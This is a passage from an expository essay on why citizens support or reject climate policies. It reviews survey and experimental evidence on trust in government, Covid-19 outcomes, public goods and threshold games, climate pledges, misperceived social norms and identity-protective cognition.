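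Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, found much the same in 20 countries that produce 72 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. They surveyed 40,680 people online between March 2021 and March 2022. In every country, at least three quarters of respondents agreed that climate change is an important problem. But only 37 per cent of those in the twelve rich countries, and 28 per cent in France, supported a carbon tax with equal cash payments. Support averaged 59 per cent in the eight middle-income countries, but this figure is less reliable because the samples there contained too many educated people from cities.

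The table shows how much of the variation in people's support for three policies was associated with each belief. The policies were a carbon tax with cash payments, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a green infrastructure programme.

| Belief | Share of the variation in support |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
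| People on low incomes would lose | 8.3% |
| Worry about the consequences of climate change | 4.2% |
| Climate change is real and caused by humans | 2.0% |
| Trust in the government | 1.6% |

The low figure for trust could understate its importance because of how the economists calculated it. They added the factors to a statistical model in every possible order and averaged what each contributed. If trust matters because it makes people believe that the refund will come and that the tax will work, it adds little whenever those beliefs are already in the model. With the eleven factors the economists list, a factor that explained 10 per cent of the variation by itself could score as low as about 1 per cent. Trust may therefore be an important source of the beliefs at the top of the table, but the survey does not show that it is. The survey also asked about trust in the government generally,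 and a person can trust a government to run hospitals but not to keep paying a refund.

People who dislike a policy for other reasons may also claim that it would hurt them. To test this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed another 1,000 Americans and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment hardly changed the answers or the links between beliefs and support for policies, which suggests that most people meant what they said.

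The economists also randomly assigned participants to watch one of two videos, both or neither. The first, two to three minutes long, described what climate change would do to the viewer's own country. The second, five minutes long, explained the three policies, including their drawbacks. For the carbon tax, it gave the rise in the petrol price and the size of the cash payment, and showed why people on low incomes would gain financially on average.

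The video about the damage did little to raise support for the policies, although it made people more willing to sign a petition and to donate money to fight deforestation. The video about the policies raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. Support rose by about 15 points from 27 per cent in Germany, and by about 9 points from 79 per cent in China. The share of respondents who believed that the poor would gain from the tax rose from 30 to 47 per cent.

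This is the best evidence here that better knowledge helps, and it concerns knowledge of policies rather than of the climate. The video may have achieved more than the information in the French survey partly because it explained how the refund works and included the costs, and partly because the French respondents had just lived through months of protest. But more than half of the viewers still did not believe that the poor would gain, minutes after the video had explained why they would. The economists measured support in the same sitting, when no opponent had replied to the video and nobody was about to pay the tax.

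Real refunds have been less persuasive. Canada and Switzerland were the two countries that paid climate rebates to households, and a study of both, summarised by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that people underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount had very little effect on support in Switzerland and lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. According to the study, attitudes there depended mostly on which party people identified with.

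### Covid-19 as a second case

During the pandemic, governments also had to ask millions of people to make sacrifices for a common benefit, and to rely on experts whose claims most people could not check. Unlike a carbon tax, vaccination protects the recipient at once, so a person who refuses it out of distrust may be harmed personally.

Before 2020, experts had scored countries on how well they could handle an epidemic. One of these scorecards, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first in 2019. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, compared such scores with how COVID-19 affected 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021.

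The researchers first estimated how many people had caught the virus in each country, correcting for cases and deaths that governments had missed. They then adjusted the infection rates for things that policy cannot quickly change, such as the season, altitude, income and population density. Finally, they compared the adjusted rates, and the share of infected people who died, with each of 28 other characteristics. Because testing 28 characteristics can produce some matches by luck, they counted a link only if the probability of one that strong arising by chance was below about 0.18 per cent.

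None of the preparedness scores had a meaningful link with infections or the death rate among the infected. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but had low adjusted infection rates. Countries with more trust in the government and in other people tended to have fewer infections, while those with more corruption tended to have more. Trust in science had no statistically significant link with infections.

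Bollyky and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the links were causal and every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which ranks higher than about three quarters of countries. The world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections with Denmark's trust in government (margin of error 5.7 to 17.8 per cent) and 40.3 per cent fewer with its social trust (24.3 to 51.4 per cent). Higher trust was associated with fewer infections but not with better survival after infection. This is consistent with trust leading people to keep their distance and get vaccinated, and vaccination rates were higher in richer countries with more trust.

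The institute that produced the study announced it under the headline IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022). The paper itself is more careful, and states that it was not designed to show what caused the differences between countries. There are several reasons for that caution:

- **Other differences between countries.** Low trust in other people goes closely with inequality and corruption. The researchers tested each characteristic separately, so the figure for trust may include effects of the other two. Trust in government accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in infections and trust in other people for about 17 per cent.
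- **Causation in the other direction.** People may lose trust in a government because many of their neighbours die. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, describes a comparison of countries in which more deaths went with less trust in the government's pandemic policy. Some of the trust surveys in the *Lancet* study ran as late as 2021.
- **Change over time.** A real effect might not last from one phase of a pandemic to the next.

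To deal with reverse causation, Casey used trust measured before the pandemic in 35 mostly rich countries. By mid-November 2020, countries where 10 more people in every hundred trusted the government had about 75 fewer deaths per million people. Trust in government alone accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in deaths, and authoritarian governments did no better than others. Pre-pandemic trust mattered less as the pandemic went on.

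The change was even sharper in Germany. According to *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the states with the most trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths in the first year but the largest increases in the second and third. Perhaps those states had only postponed some deaths, because they still had more vulnerable people whom the virus had not reached. With only 16 states to compare, it is hard to be sure of any explanation.

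Research on trust in other people and in science is less consistent. Casey describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in science had the strongest link to fewer deaths, while trust in other people was linked to more deaths. The suggested explanation was that people drop their precautions among those they trust. Trust in government was also linked to fewer deaths in that study. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality*, which covers 213 countries, also links trust in politicians to fewer deaths. The link with trust in government is therefore fairly consistent, though one comparison Casey reviews found no real difference.

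Preparation was still useful, though a quick reading of the *Lancet* study might suggest otherwise. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared the index's scores with deaths, after correcting for under-reporting and each population's age. According to a summary by the GHS Index, most of the countries with strong capacity to handle an epidemic had lower death rates than less prepared ones. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, so they had an interest in the result.

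A newer comparison partly explains the disagreement. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 59 countries and found that those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But rich countries averaged 58 points and emerging economies 47, and the link mostly disappeared within each group. The scores seem to have measured advantages that come with wealth, and the *Lancet* study had already adjusted for income.

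Trust may even affect how complete the data on a pandemic are. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, countries where people trusted health workers had more complete data, possibly because people who trust them are more willing to take a test. Trust in the government showed no such link.

### Whether distrust is a mistake

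Distrust of governments is common. In September 2025, 17 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. When pollsters first asked the question in 1958, about three quarters did. Across 30 mostly rich countries that the OECD surveyed in late 2023, 39 per cent of people trusted their national government and 44 per cent had little or no trust in it. Trust in scientists is higher, and about three quarters of Americans in Pew's recent polls had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

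Some of this distrust is justified. If a government keeps only 60 per cent of its promises about refunds, the woman who would pay 80 euros more for fuel is right to distrust it and reject the tax. If it keeps 95 per cent of them, she can expect to gain about 24 euros a year, so she would be wrong to oppose the tax. Better reasoning would bring people's trust closer to what their government deserves, which would raise support for a carbon tax with a refund under honest governments and reduce it under corrupt ones.

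Distrust of the government could explain why French respondents might doubt that it would pay the 110 euros, but whether that sum would exceed their extra fuel costs was mostly arithmetic. While 70 per cent would have gained, only 14 per cent expected to, so some of the pessimists must have been wrong. Douenne and Fabre suspect that earlier reforms people saw as unfair had made them pessimistic about a fair one. It is reasonable to learn from experience in this way, but here it led people to reject a plan that would have paid them.

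Companies that profit from distrust can also spread it, as Exxon did by funding groups that cast doubt on climate science. A citizen who concluded that the experts disagreed was responding sensibly to misleading evidence. That kind of distrust is the easiest to attribute to a lack of knowledge, and the kind that better information is most likely to correct.

### What can raise trust

The simplest way for a government to earn trust is to keep a promise where people can see it. Suppose the woman with the 80-euro fuel bill thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her government is reliable and always pays the refund, and an 80 per cent chance that it is unreliable and has a 50 per cent chance of paying in any given year. She then sees a 60 per cent chance of getting the first refund and votes against the tax. If the refund comes anyway, she puts the chance of the next one at 67 per cent. After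 two payments she puts it at 75 per cent, just enough for her to support the tax. But a single missed payment would prove to her that the government is unreliable, and no number of later payments would restore her trust.

On this reasoning, a government should pay the refund before it collects the tax. It would still have to pass the law while most voters oppose it, and voters would have to notice the payments. The evidence from Canada and Switzerland suggests that many voters there did not notice them, or did not count them in the policy's favour.

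Governments can also choose policies that need less trust. In the rich countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, 38 per cent of people supported a carbon tax whose revenue went to all households in equal payments, and 63 per cent supported one that paid for environmental infrastructure. People may think a new railway cuts more emissions than a cheque, and with a railway they may find it easier to see that the government has spent the money as promised. In France, too, people preferred public investment and rules to taxes, and Douenne and Fabre recommend building alternatives such as public transport before extending carbon prices. This order costs more at the start, and people still have to trust the government to complete the projects.

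During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa between 2013 and 2016, governments worked to regain people's trust, and Bollyky and colleagues credit this effort with helping to end the epidemic. In Liberia, communities celebrated survivors, and young leaders, pastors and imams learned to visit households every day and identify the sick. In Sierra Leone, local teams worked with the World Health Organization to make people more willing to take part in vaccine trials. In surveys in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines.

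These examples are encouraging but don't show how much the trust-building achieved, since treatment centres and safer burials also helped to stop the disease. Casey warns that countries cannot easily copy each other's institutions and cultures. The use of pastors and imams still suggests that a distrusted government can speak through someone people already believe. During Covid-19, some governments with a history of low trust chose politicians rather than health experts to explain the risks, and Bollyky and colleagues think this may have made people less willing to follow the advice.

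## Trust in other people and beliefs about what they will do

A government can make everyone pay for a public good if enough voters trust it. Where there is no such government, as between countries, people have to rely on social trust. Economists study social trust by having volunteers play games for real money, much like the game with ten players and a pot.

### Why cooperation fades

In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 Swiss students how many of their 20 tokens they would put in a common pot for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. Giving always reduced the giver's own earnings. About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more but tended to give a little less than the others' average. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did.

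When people play such a game for ten rounds, they typically begin by giving about half their money and end by giving very little. A mixture of conditional cooperators and free riders is enough to cause this decline, even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose three of the ten players never give, and each of the other seven gives 60 euros in the first round and then whatever the other nine players gave on average in the round before. Each of the seven gives 40 euros in the second round, 12 in the fifth, and less than 2 in the tenth. With only one free rider, the conditional cooperators would still give 21 euros each in the tenth round.

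Confusion explains some of the early giving, but much of the later decline comes from disappointment with other people, rather than from players learning that keeping the money pays better. In 1988 the American economist James Andreoni tested whether learning explained the decline by unexpectedly restarting the game after the tenth round. Contributions jumped back up, which would not have happened if players had stopped giving only because they had come to understand the rules.

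### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that groups can prevent the decline in contributions if their members can punish each other. Each token a player put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the giver lost 0.6 and the other three together gained 1.2. After every round, players saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce somebody's earnings. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round, and anyone who expected the others to be selfish would ignore the threat. But in groups that stayed together for ten rounds, about four in five players gave everything in the last round when punishment was possible, while most gave little or nothing when it was not.

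In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter put 240 students in new groups after every round, so nobody who punished a free rider would meet that person again. More than 80 per cent still punished someone at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less. Players said that free riders made them angry, and the free riders expected this anger. If the players had reasoned only about their own earnings, they would have kept their money instead of paying to punish, and cooperation would have collapsed.

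Punishment costs both the person who imposes it and the one who receives it, and in short games it can cancel the group's gains from cooperating. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in 2008 that groups playing for 50 rounds earned more with punishment than without it, because by then the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep people cooperating.

Punishment also doesn't work everywhere. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same ten-round game with students in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, those in Boston gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, and those in Athens about 6. In Athens, Riyadh, Muscat and some other cities, many players punished people who had given more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. Such punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people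 thought it acceptable to dodge taxes or fares. The rules were the same in every city, so the differences must come from what players expected of each other and thought fair.

In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* (World Bank, 2008), Irwin concludes that cooperators should be able to punish defectors while still cooperating themselves, and that the public should get more and faster information about who is cooperating. A tariff on countries outside a climate club would allow such punishment, though governments find it much harder to punish each other than students in experiments do.

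### Pastures, canals and the atmosphere

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had managed a shared resource for generations without government control or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. Among the irrigation farmers around Valencia in Spain, monitoring took almost no effort, because a farmer waiting for his turn at the canal could see whether his neighbour took too much water.

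Ostrom compared such cases with others in which users had ruined the resource. The successful communities usually had clear limits on who could use it, rules that suited local conditions and that the users could change, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Their members watched each other and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily. Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed 91 studies and found support for most of these features.

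Baron claims that fishers will limit their catch only if they face punishment for over-fishing. If he meant punishment by a state, Ostrom's cases count against the claim, because users can set up the punishment themselves. The cases also support the objection that knowing how to organise cooperation is a kind of knowledge. Over several centuries, the villagers of Törbel worked out which rules their neighbours would keep, without being unusually clever or generous.

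The atmosphere lacks the features that have let some communities manage shared resources themselves. It has eight billion users, nobody can exclude any of them, and many of those who will suffer most are not yet born. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Elinor Ostrom did not expect a single world agreement to solve the problem. She recommended that cities, regions and countries act without waiting for one, since people can see more easily what others nearby are doing.

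### A danger point that everyone knows

Some public goods are worth little until people have contributed enough to avoid a disaster. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six students 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account held 120 euros at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it held less, they all risked losing that money.

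A player who paid a fair share of 20 euros kept the other 20 if the group reached its target. When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, players who all gave nothing could expect only 4 euros each, and five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, giving nothing was worth 20 euros on average, the same as paying, and one group in ten succeeded. At 10 per cent, giving nothing was worth 36 euros, more than paying, and no group succeeded. The groups that failed at the highest risk had collected 113 euros on average, 7 short of the target. Their players had good reason to make up the difference, but could not talk to each other about who should pay.

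Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game once, in groups of ten, and varied what the players knew. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each, representing cheap cuts in emissions, and ten more at 1 euro each, representing the expensive removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost 15 euros. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips for themselves, but neither was binding.

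A fair share of 15 chips costs 6 euros. If the other nine players buy theirs, a player who buys none saves 6 euros but loses 15.75, so anyone who expects the others to buy does better by buying too. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. In each of the other two, one player caused the failure by buying far fewer chips than promised. In another version, players knew the threshold but not the exact loss, only that it would be between 10 and 20 euros, and all ten groups reached the threshold.

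Cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Groups bought 77 chips on average, or 80 when the size of the loss was also uncertain. Disaster was certain for 16 of these 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely for the other four, and it struck all 20.

The cause is how much one more expensive chip is worth to its buyer. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the group has 149, the next chip saves its buyer 15 euros. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each player, and every chip also pays each player 5 cents. The buyer therefore spends 1 euro and gets 20 cents back, while the group gains 2 euros. A player in the game with the pot faces the same trade-off. Better knowledge of where the threshold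 lies can therefore turn a collective action problem into a coordination problem.

A later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how precise that knowledge must be. The table combines its results, as summarised by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with the value of an expensive chip to its buyer, calculated as above.

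| Where the threshold lies | Return on a 1-euro chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

A chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed four fifths of the uncertainty but would not have saved any group.

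Countries learn more about climate change while they are already acting on it, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of a warning halfway through a game. They used Milinski's game, with Australian dollars, a 90 per cent loss for failure, and proposals and pledges in the first and sixth rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars. Others knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars, and some of these groups unexpectedly learned in the sixth round that the range was narrower.

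| What the group knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning did not help. The narrow one raised payments, but with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be chance. Even with the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups collected enough to be completely safe, though this required just 22 dollars from each player instead of 20.

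Uncertainty did less harm here than in the one-round game, perhaps because players could see each other contributing and respond. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which groups facing an uncertain threshold gave more than groups facing no threshold. Climate scientists' warnings about tipping points may therefore help even while they are vague.

Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if avoiding a known threshold is worth far more than it costs, the danger is enough to make countries keep an agreement without tariffs or courts. But governments chose the Paris limits of 1.5°C and 2°C as goals, and scientists have not located a threshold at either. One estimate that Hurlstone and colleagues cite puts the level of carbon dioxide that would endanger the large ice sheets anywhere from 350 to 550 parts per million. That range extends about 22 per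 cent either side of its midpoint, which makes it wider than the range in the warning that partly worked in their experiment and narrower than the range in the one that failed, though laboratory percentages do not translate directly into real ones.

The surest way to locate a tipping point is to come close to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. Precise knowledge could also discourage countries, because if scientists showed that the world had already crossed a tipping point, avoiding it would no longer be a reason to cut emissions. Learning how much damage a disaster would do made no difference to the students' success, so better estimates of climate damage may matter less for cooperation than better estimates of where the tipping point is.

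### Pledges

In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, players pledged about the same amount whether or not they knew the threshold, but most kept their pledges only when they knew it. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Where the threshold was uncertain, groups pledged about 158 chips and bought 77, and 82 per cent of players fell short of their pledges. Players in these groups also tended to propose high targets in the hope of getting others to buy more. Trust was higher in the groups that knew the threshold, because everyone could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word.

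The Paris Agreement relies on countries reviewing each other's pledges. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether such reviews help by having 195 students play a game in groups of five. Each player could buy up to five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones. Once a group had bought 50 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of a 20-euro loss, which reached zero at 100 chips. An expensive chip in that range brought the group 2.25 euros but its buyer only 45 cents, less than it cost, so selfish players would buy none.

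In some groups, players graded each other on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, midway through the contributions or at the end. Knowing that they would be graded raised the groups' targets and, through them, their pledges, but had much less effect on contributions. The largest increase in contributions was 19 per cent, among players who expected their grades at the end, and even that could be due to chance. This increase cut the average risk of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. With or without grades, targets exceeded pledges and pledges exceeded contributions. Players who pledged little hardly ever gave much, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes almost nothing, so only small pledges were believable. Players also gave themselves better grades than they got from the others.

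Pledges can also fail in the opposite way. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, put 371 people from the National University of Singapore in groups of three. Each person chose to produce from 0 to 40 units, and the more the group produced, the more likely each member was to suffer a disaster and earn nothing that round. By the game's formula, three selfish players would produce about 26 units each and face a 61 per cent risk of disaster. At 19 units each, the risk would be 32 per cent, and each would earn about a quarter more on average.

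Groups could vote on pledges that the members proposed for themselves, and each member then decided whether to join. In some versions, members who broke a pledge paid a fine, and in some, members competed for a reputation prize, a tree planted in the winner's name. Most members joined and kept their pledges. But they had pledged too little, and neither the pledges nor the fines nor the prize reduced emissions. The fines applied only to broken pledges, so they gave members no reason to make ambitious ones.

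National climate pledges have at least this second weakness, since they fall far short of UNEP's path. Countries may also fail to keep even those pledges.

Talking can help more than numbers alone. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alessandro Tavoni and others split groups into three rich and three poor players and made the poor players pay for the first three rounds while the rich paid nothing. Players who could not communicate kept to this pattern. When players could announce their intended contributions, success became much more likely, because rich players could signal that they would make up the difference and poor players believed them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports similar gains when players could share their mood and expectations. The messages did not change the behavior of committed free riders, but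 they kept the more generous players from giving up when the group fell behind.

### What people think others would give

Outside the laboratory, people can only guess how many of their fellow citizens are free riders. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk measured these guesses in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). In a Gallup poll in 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Then they asked how many out of 100 people in the country would do the same.

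In a survey of 125 countries, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, and another 6 per cent would give less. Willingness was lower in the richest fifth of countries, at 62 per cent, than in the poorest fifth, at 78 per cent. On average, people thought that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give 1 per cent, and the average guess was too low in every country. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but think that most others do not.

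People who expected more others to contribute were also more willing to contribute themselves. Each additional percentage point in a respondent's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that the respondent would contribute. If higher guesses made people more willing, correcting the full 26-point underestimate would raise the share of willing people by 12 points. Falk told Anthropocene Magazine, in *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024), that informing people of the true figure could be an effective strategy. But people also tend to guess others' views from their own. Someone who would never contribute may therefore assume that few others would, and learning the true figure would not change that person's mind.

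*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024) tested whether telling Americans what other Americans do and think about global warming changes their own behaviour. Participants divided 450 dollars between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choices of a randomly drawn few. Those who learned that 62 per cent of Americans try to fight global warming gave 12 dollars more than those told neither figure. Those who learned that 79 per cent think people should try gave 16 dollars more. Support for climate policies rose too.

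These gains are real but small, at 5 to 6 per cent of an average donation of about 255 dollars. They were largest among people who doubted that climate change is happening or dangerous, which is unusual because facts about the climate rarely influence that group. Telling participants what most Americans do reduced the 142-dollar gap in donations between believers and doubters by 27 per cent. However, participants were giving away money they had only a small chance of receiving, and they did so within minutes of reading the figure.

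Later tests were less encouraging. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes one that surveyed 2,801 Germans twice, about two weeks apart. On average, they already had a fairly accurate idea of public support. Those who had underestimated it corrected their view after seeing the real figures, and the correction lasted until the second survey. Their own beliefs, policy preferences and plans to change their habits stayed the same. They briefly thought climate policies more feasible, but this had faded by the second survey.

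Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, ran an experiment with 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many of their compatriots accept that humans cause climate change, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the true share had almost no effect, except perhaps to make them slightly more willing to voice an opinion. Geiger and colleagues note that many earlier experiments used invented figures, which may exaggerate public agreement and therefore the effect of telling people about it.

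People can overestimate how many others will do what they say. Kevin Tiede and two colleagues at the University of Erfurt surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States in 2024 and 2025. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of participants in one survey said they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but 4 per cent did so when the researchers offered them the chance. Participants guessed almost correctly that 34 per cent of the others would say yes, but their guess that 23 per cent would give was nearly six times too high.

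People can be too pessimistic about what others say and too optimistic about what they do. Tiede and his colleagues found a simpler pattern behind both errors. People overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, because their guesses move toward the middle when they are unsure. This would explain much of the global gap without assuming that people are especially pessimistic about the climate. It also means that telling conditional cooperators the whole truth could backfire, because they might give less if they learned how few others give.

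In two further surveys, the researchers told some participants that 68 per cent of people had said they were willing to give, told others that 4 per cent had given, and told a third group nothing. Milligan reports that the 68 per cent figure made people more willing to donate, but the University of Erfurt said in its announcement that willingness did not rise. In both accounts, telling people the truth about others was not enough to change what they did.

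The 4 per cent is still a poor measure of how much people would contribute to a shared effort. A conditional cooperator who donates to WWF today has no assurance that anybody else will. Tiede also cautioned that people might have donated more if they had been given more time and a free choice of charity. The 37 per cent who said yes may have been imagining a scheme where everyone pays, which usually means a tax. But in rich countries, far fewer people supported the carbon tax that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues described than told Gallup they would give 1 per cent of their income.

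Policymakers also misjudge public support for climate action. Researchers at Oxford asked delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly, where governments discuss environmental policy, to estimate what share of people worldwide would contribute part of their income. The delegates underestimated the figure about as much as the general public does, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*. A minister who makes this mistake may drop a policy that would have passed, while one who takes at face value the 69 per cent who said they would contribute may propose a tax and lose votes at the next election because some of them did not mean it.

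## Whether better reasoning brings citizens to agree

People who want more action on climate change often assume that those who disagree with them lack information, and would worry as much as scientists do if they learned what scientists know. Researchers call this the information-deficit view. A gloomier version holds that people lack the habit of careful thought more than they lack facts, and that they judge dangers quickly and by feel, so a terrorist attack frightens them more than a slow rise in temperature.

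Both versions make predictions that a survey can test. People who know more science or reason better with numbers should worry more about the climate. People with opposed values should also agree more as their knowledge and ability rise.

### What the ablest Americans believed

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested these predictions in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, using a January 2010 survey of a representative sample of 1,540 US adults. Participants rated the risk that climate change poses to health, safety or prosperity from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.7.

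They also took two tests. The first had eight basic science questions. One asked whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and 68 per cent got it right. The second had fourteen problems and measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Only 12 per cent gave the right answer, 5 cents.

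People who scored higher were slightly less worried about the climate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who led the study, explained this to a reporter on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. The less worried half of the public answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and the more worried half 12.3. That is practically no difference, but the information-deficit view predicts that the more worried half would score clearly higher.

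Values mattered much more. Kahan and colleagues measured them with twelve questions, such as whether the government interferes too much in people's lives and whether society would be better off if wealth were more equal. People who favoured social rank and disliked government interference, whom the researchers call hierarchical individualists, rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who had the opposite outlook, rated it at 7.4.

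This gap was widest among the people who reason best. If poor reasoning were the cause, it should have been narrowest among them. Between people who scored well below average on the tests and people who scored well above it, the concern predicted by the study's statistical model falls from 3.5 to 2.7 among those with strongly hierarchical and individualist values. It rises from 8.2 to 8.4 among those with strongly egalitarian and communitarian values. The gap therefore grows by about one point, from about 4.7 to about 5.7.

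The study became famous for this widening, but the size of the gap at every level of ability is more striking. Values accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in concern. Allowing the gap to grow with ability raised that to 31 per cent, an improvement that was barely statistically significant. The science questions also covered physics and biology. Someone can know that electrons are smaller than atoms without knowing how carbon dioxide traps heat, so the survey is weak evidence about the effect of knowing about the climate itself.

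### Why a wrong belief can pay

Kahan and colleagues explained their result with an argument about incentives that builds on Anthony Downs's idea of rational ignorance. Suppose a country of 10 million people must choose between two climate policies, and the better one is worth 1,000 euros more to each of them. One vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. A voter would pick the better policy 60 per cent of the time without studying the issue, and 90 per cent of the time after an evening of study, which takes up leisure she values at 20 euros.

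Studying is worth 0.3 × 1,000 euros ÷ 1,000,000 to her, or 0.03 cents. It is worth 10 million times as much to the whole country, or 3,000 euros. Informed voting is therefore a public good, and a voter who cares only about her own money stays ignorant for the same reason that a player keeps the 100 euros out of the pot.

The calculation changes if a voter cares even slightly about other people. If she values a stranger's gain of one euro at just 1 cent, her evening brings her about 30 euros' worth of satisfaction and is worth the trouble. That may be why many people do follow politics. Rational ignorance also predicts that people will know little and hold their opinions loosely, so it doesn't explain why well-informed people firmly hold opposite opinions.

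Kahan added that other people reward or penalize some beliefs. He and his colleagues imagined an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who says he is anxious about climate change and finds his coworkers shunning him. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax can expect the same from her coworkers. Since being right would not let either of them change the climate, and disagreeing with the people around them could lose them friends, each would be better off with the belief that fits the group, whether or not it is true.

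If an evening of study led the refinery worker to a view that lost him 500 euros' worth of goodwill, he would need to value a stranger's euro at about 17 cents, not 1 cent, for the evening to be worthwhile. Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for the habit of fitting one's beliefs to one's group. It may be instrumentally rational, because it serves a goal the person has, though it is epistemically irrational. When millions of people do it at once, a country cannot agree on facts that all its citizens need.

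On this account, ability makes matters worse, because people who are good with numbers and arguments are better at finding evidence that suits their group and explaining away the rest. Better reasoning would then harm the public, just as it harms the world when a selfish minister learns exactly how little his country gains from its own emission cuts.

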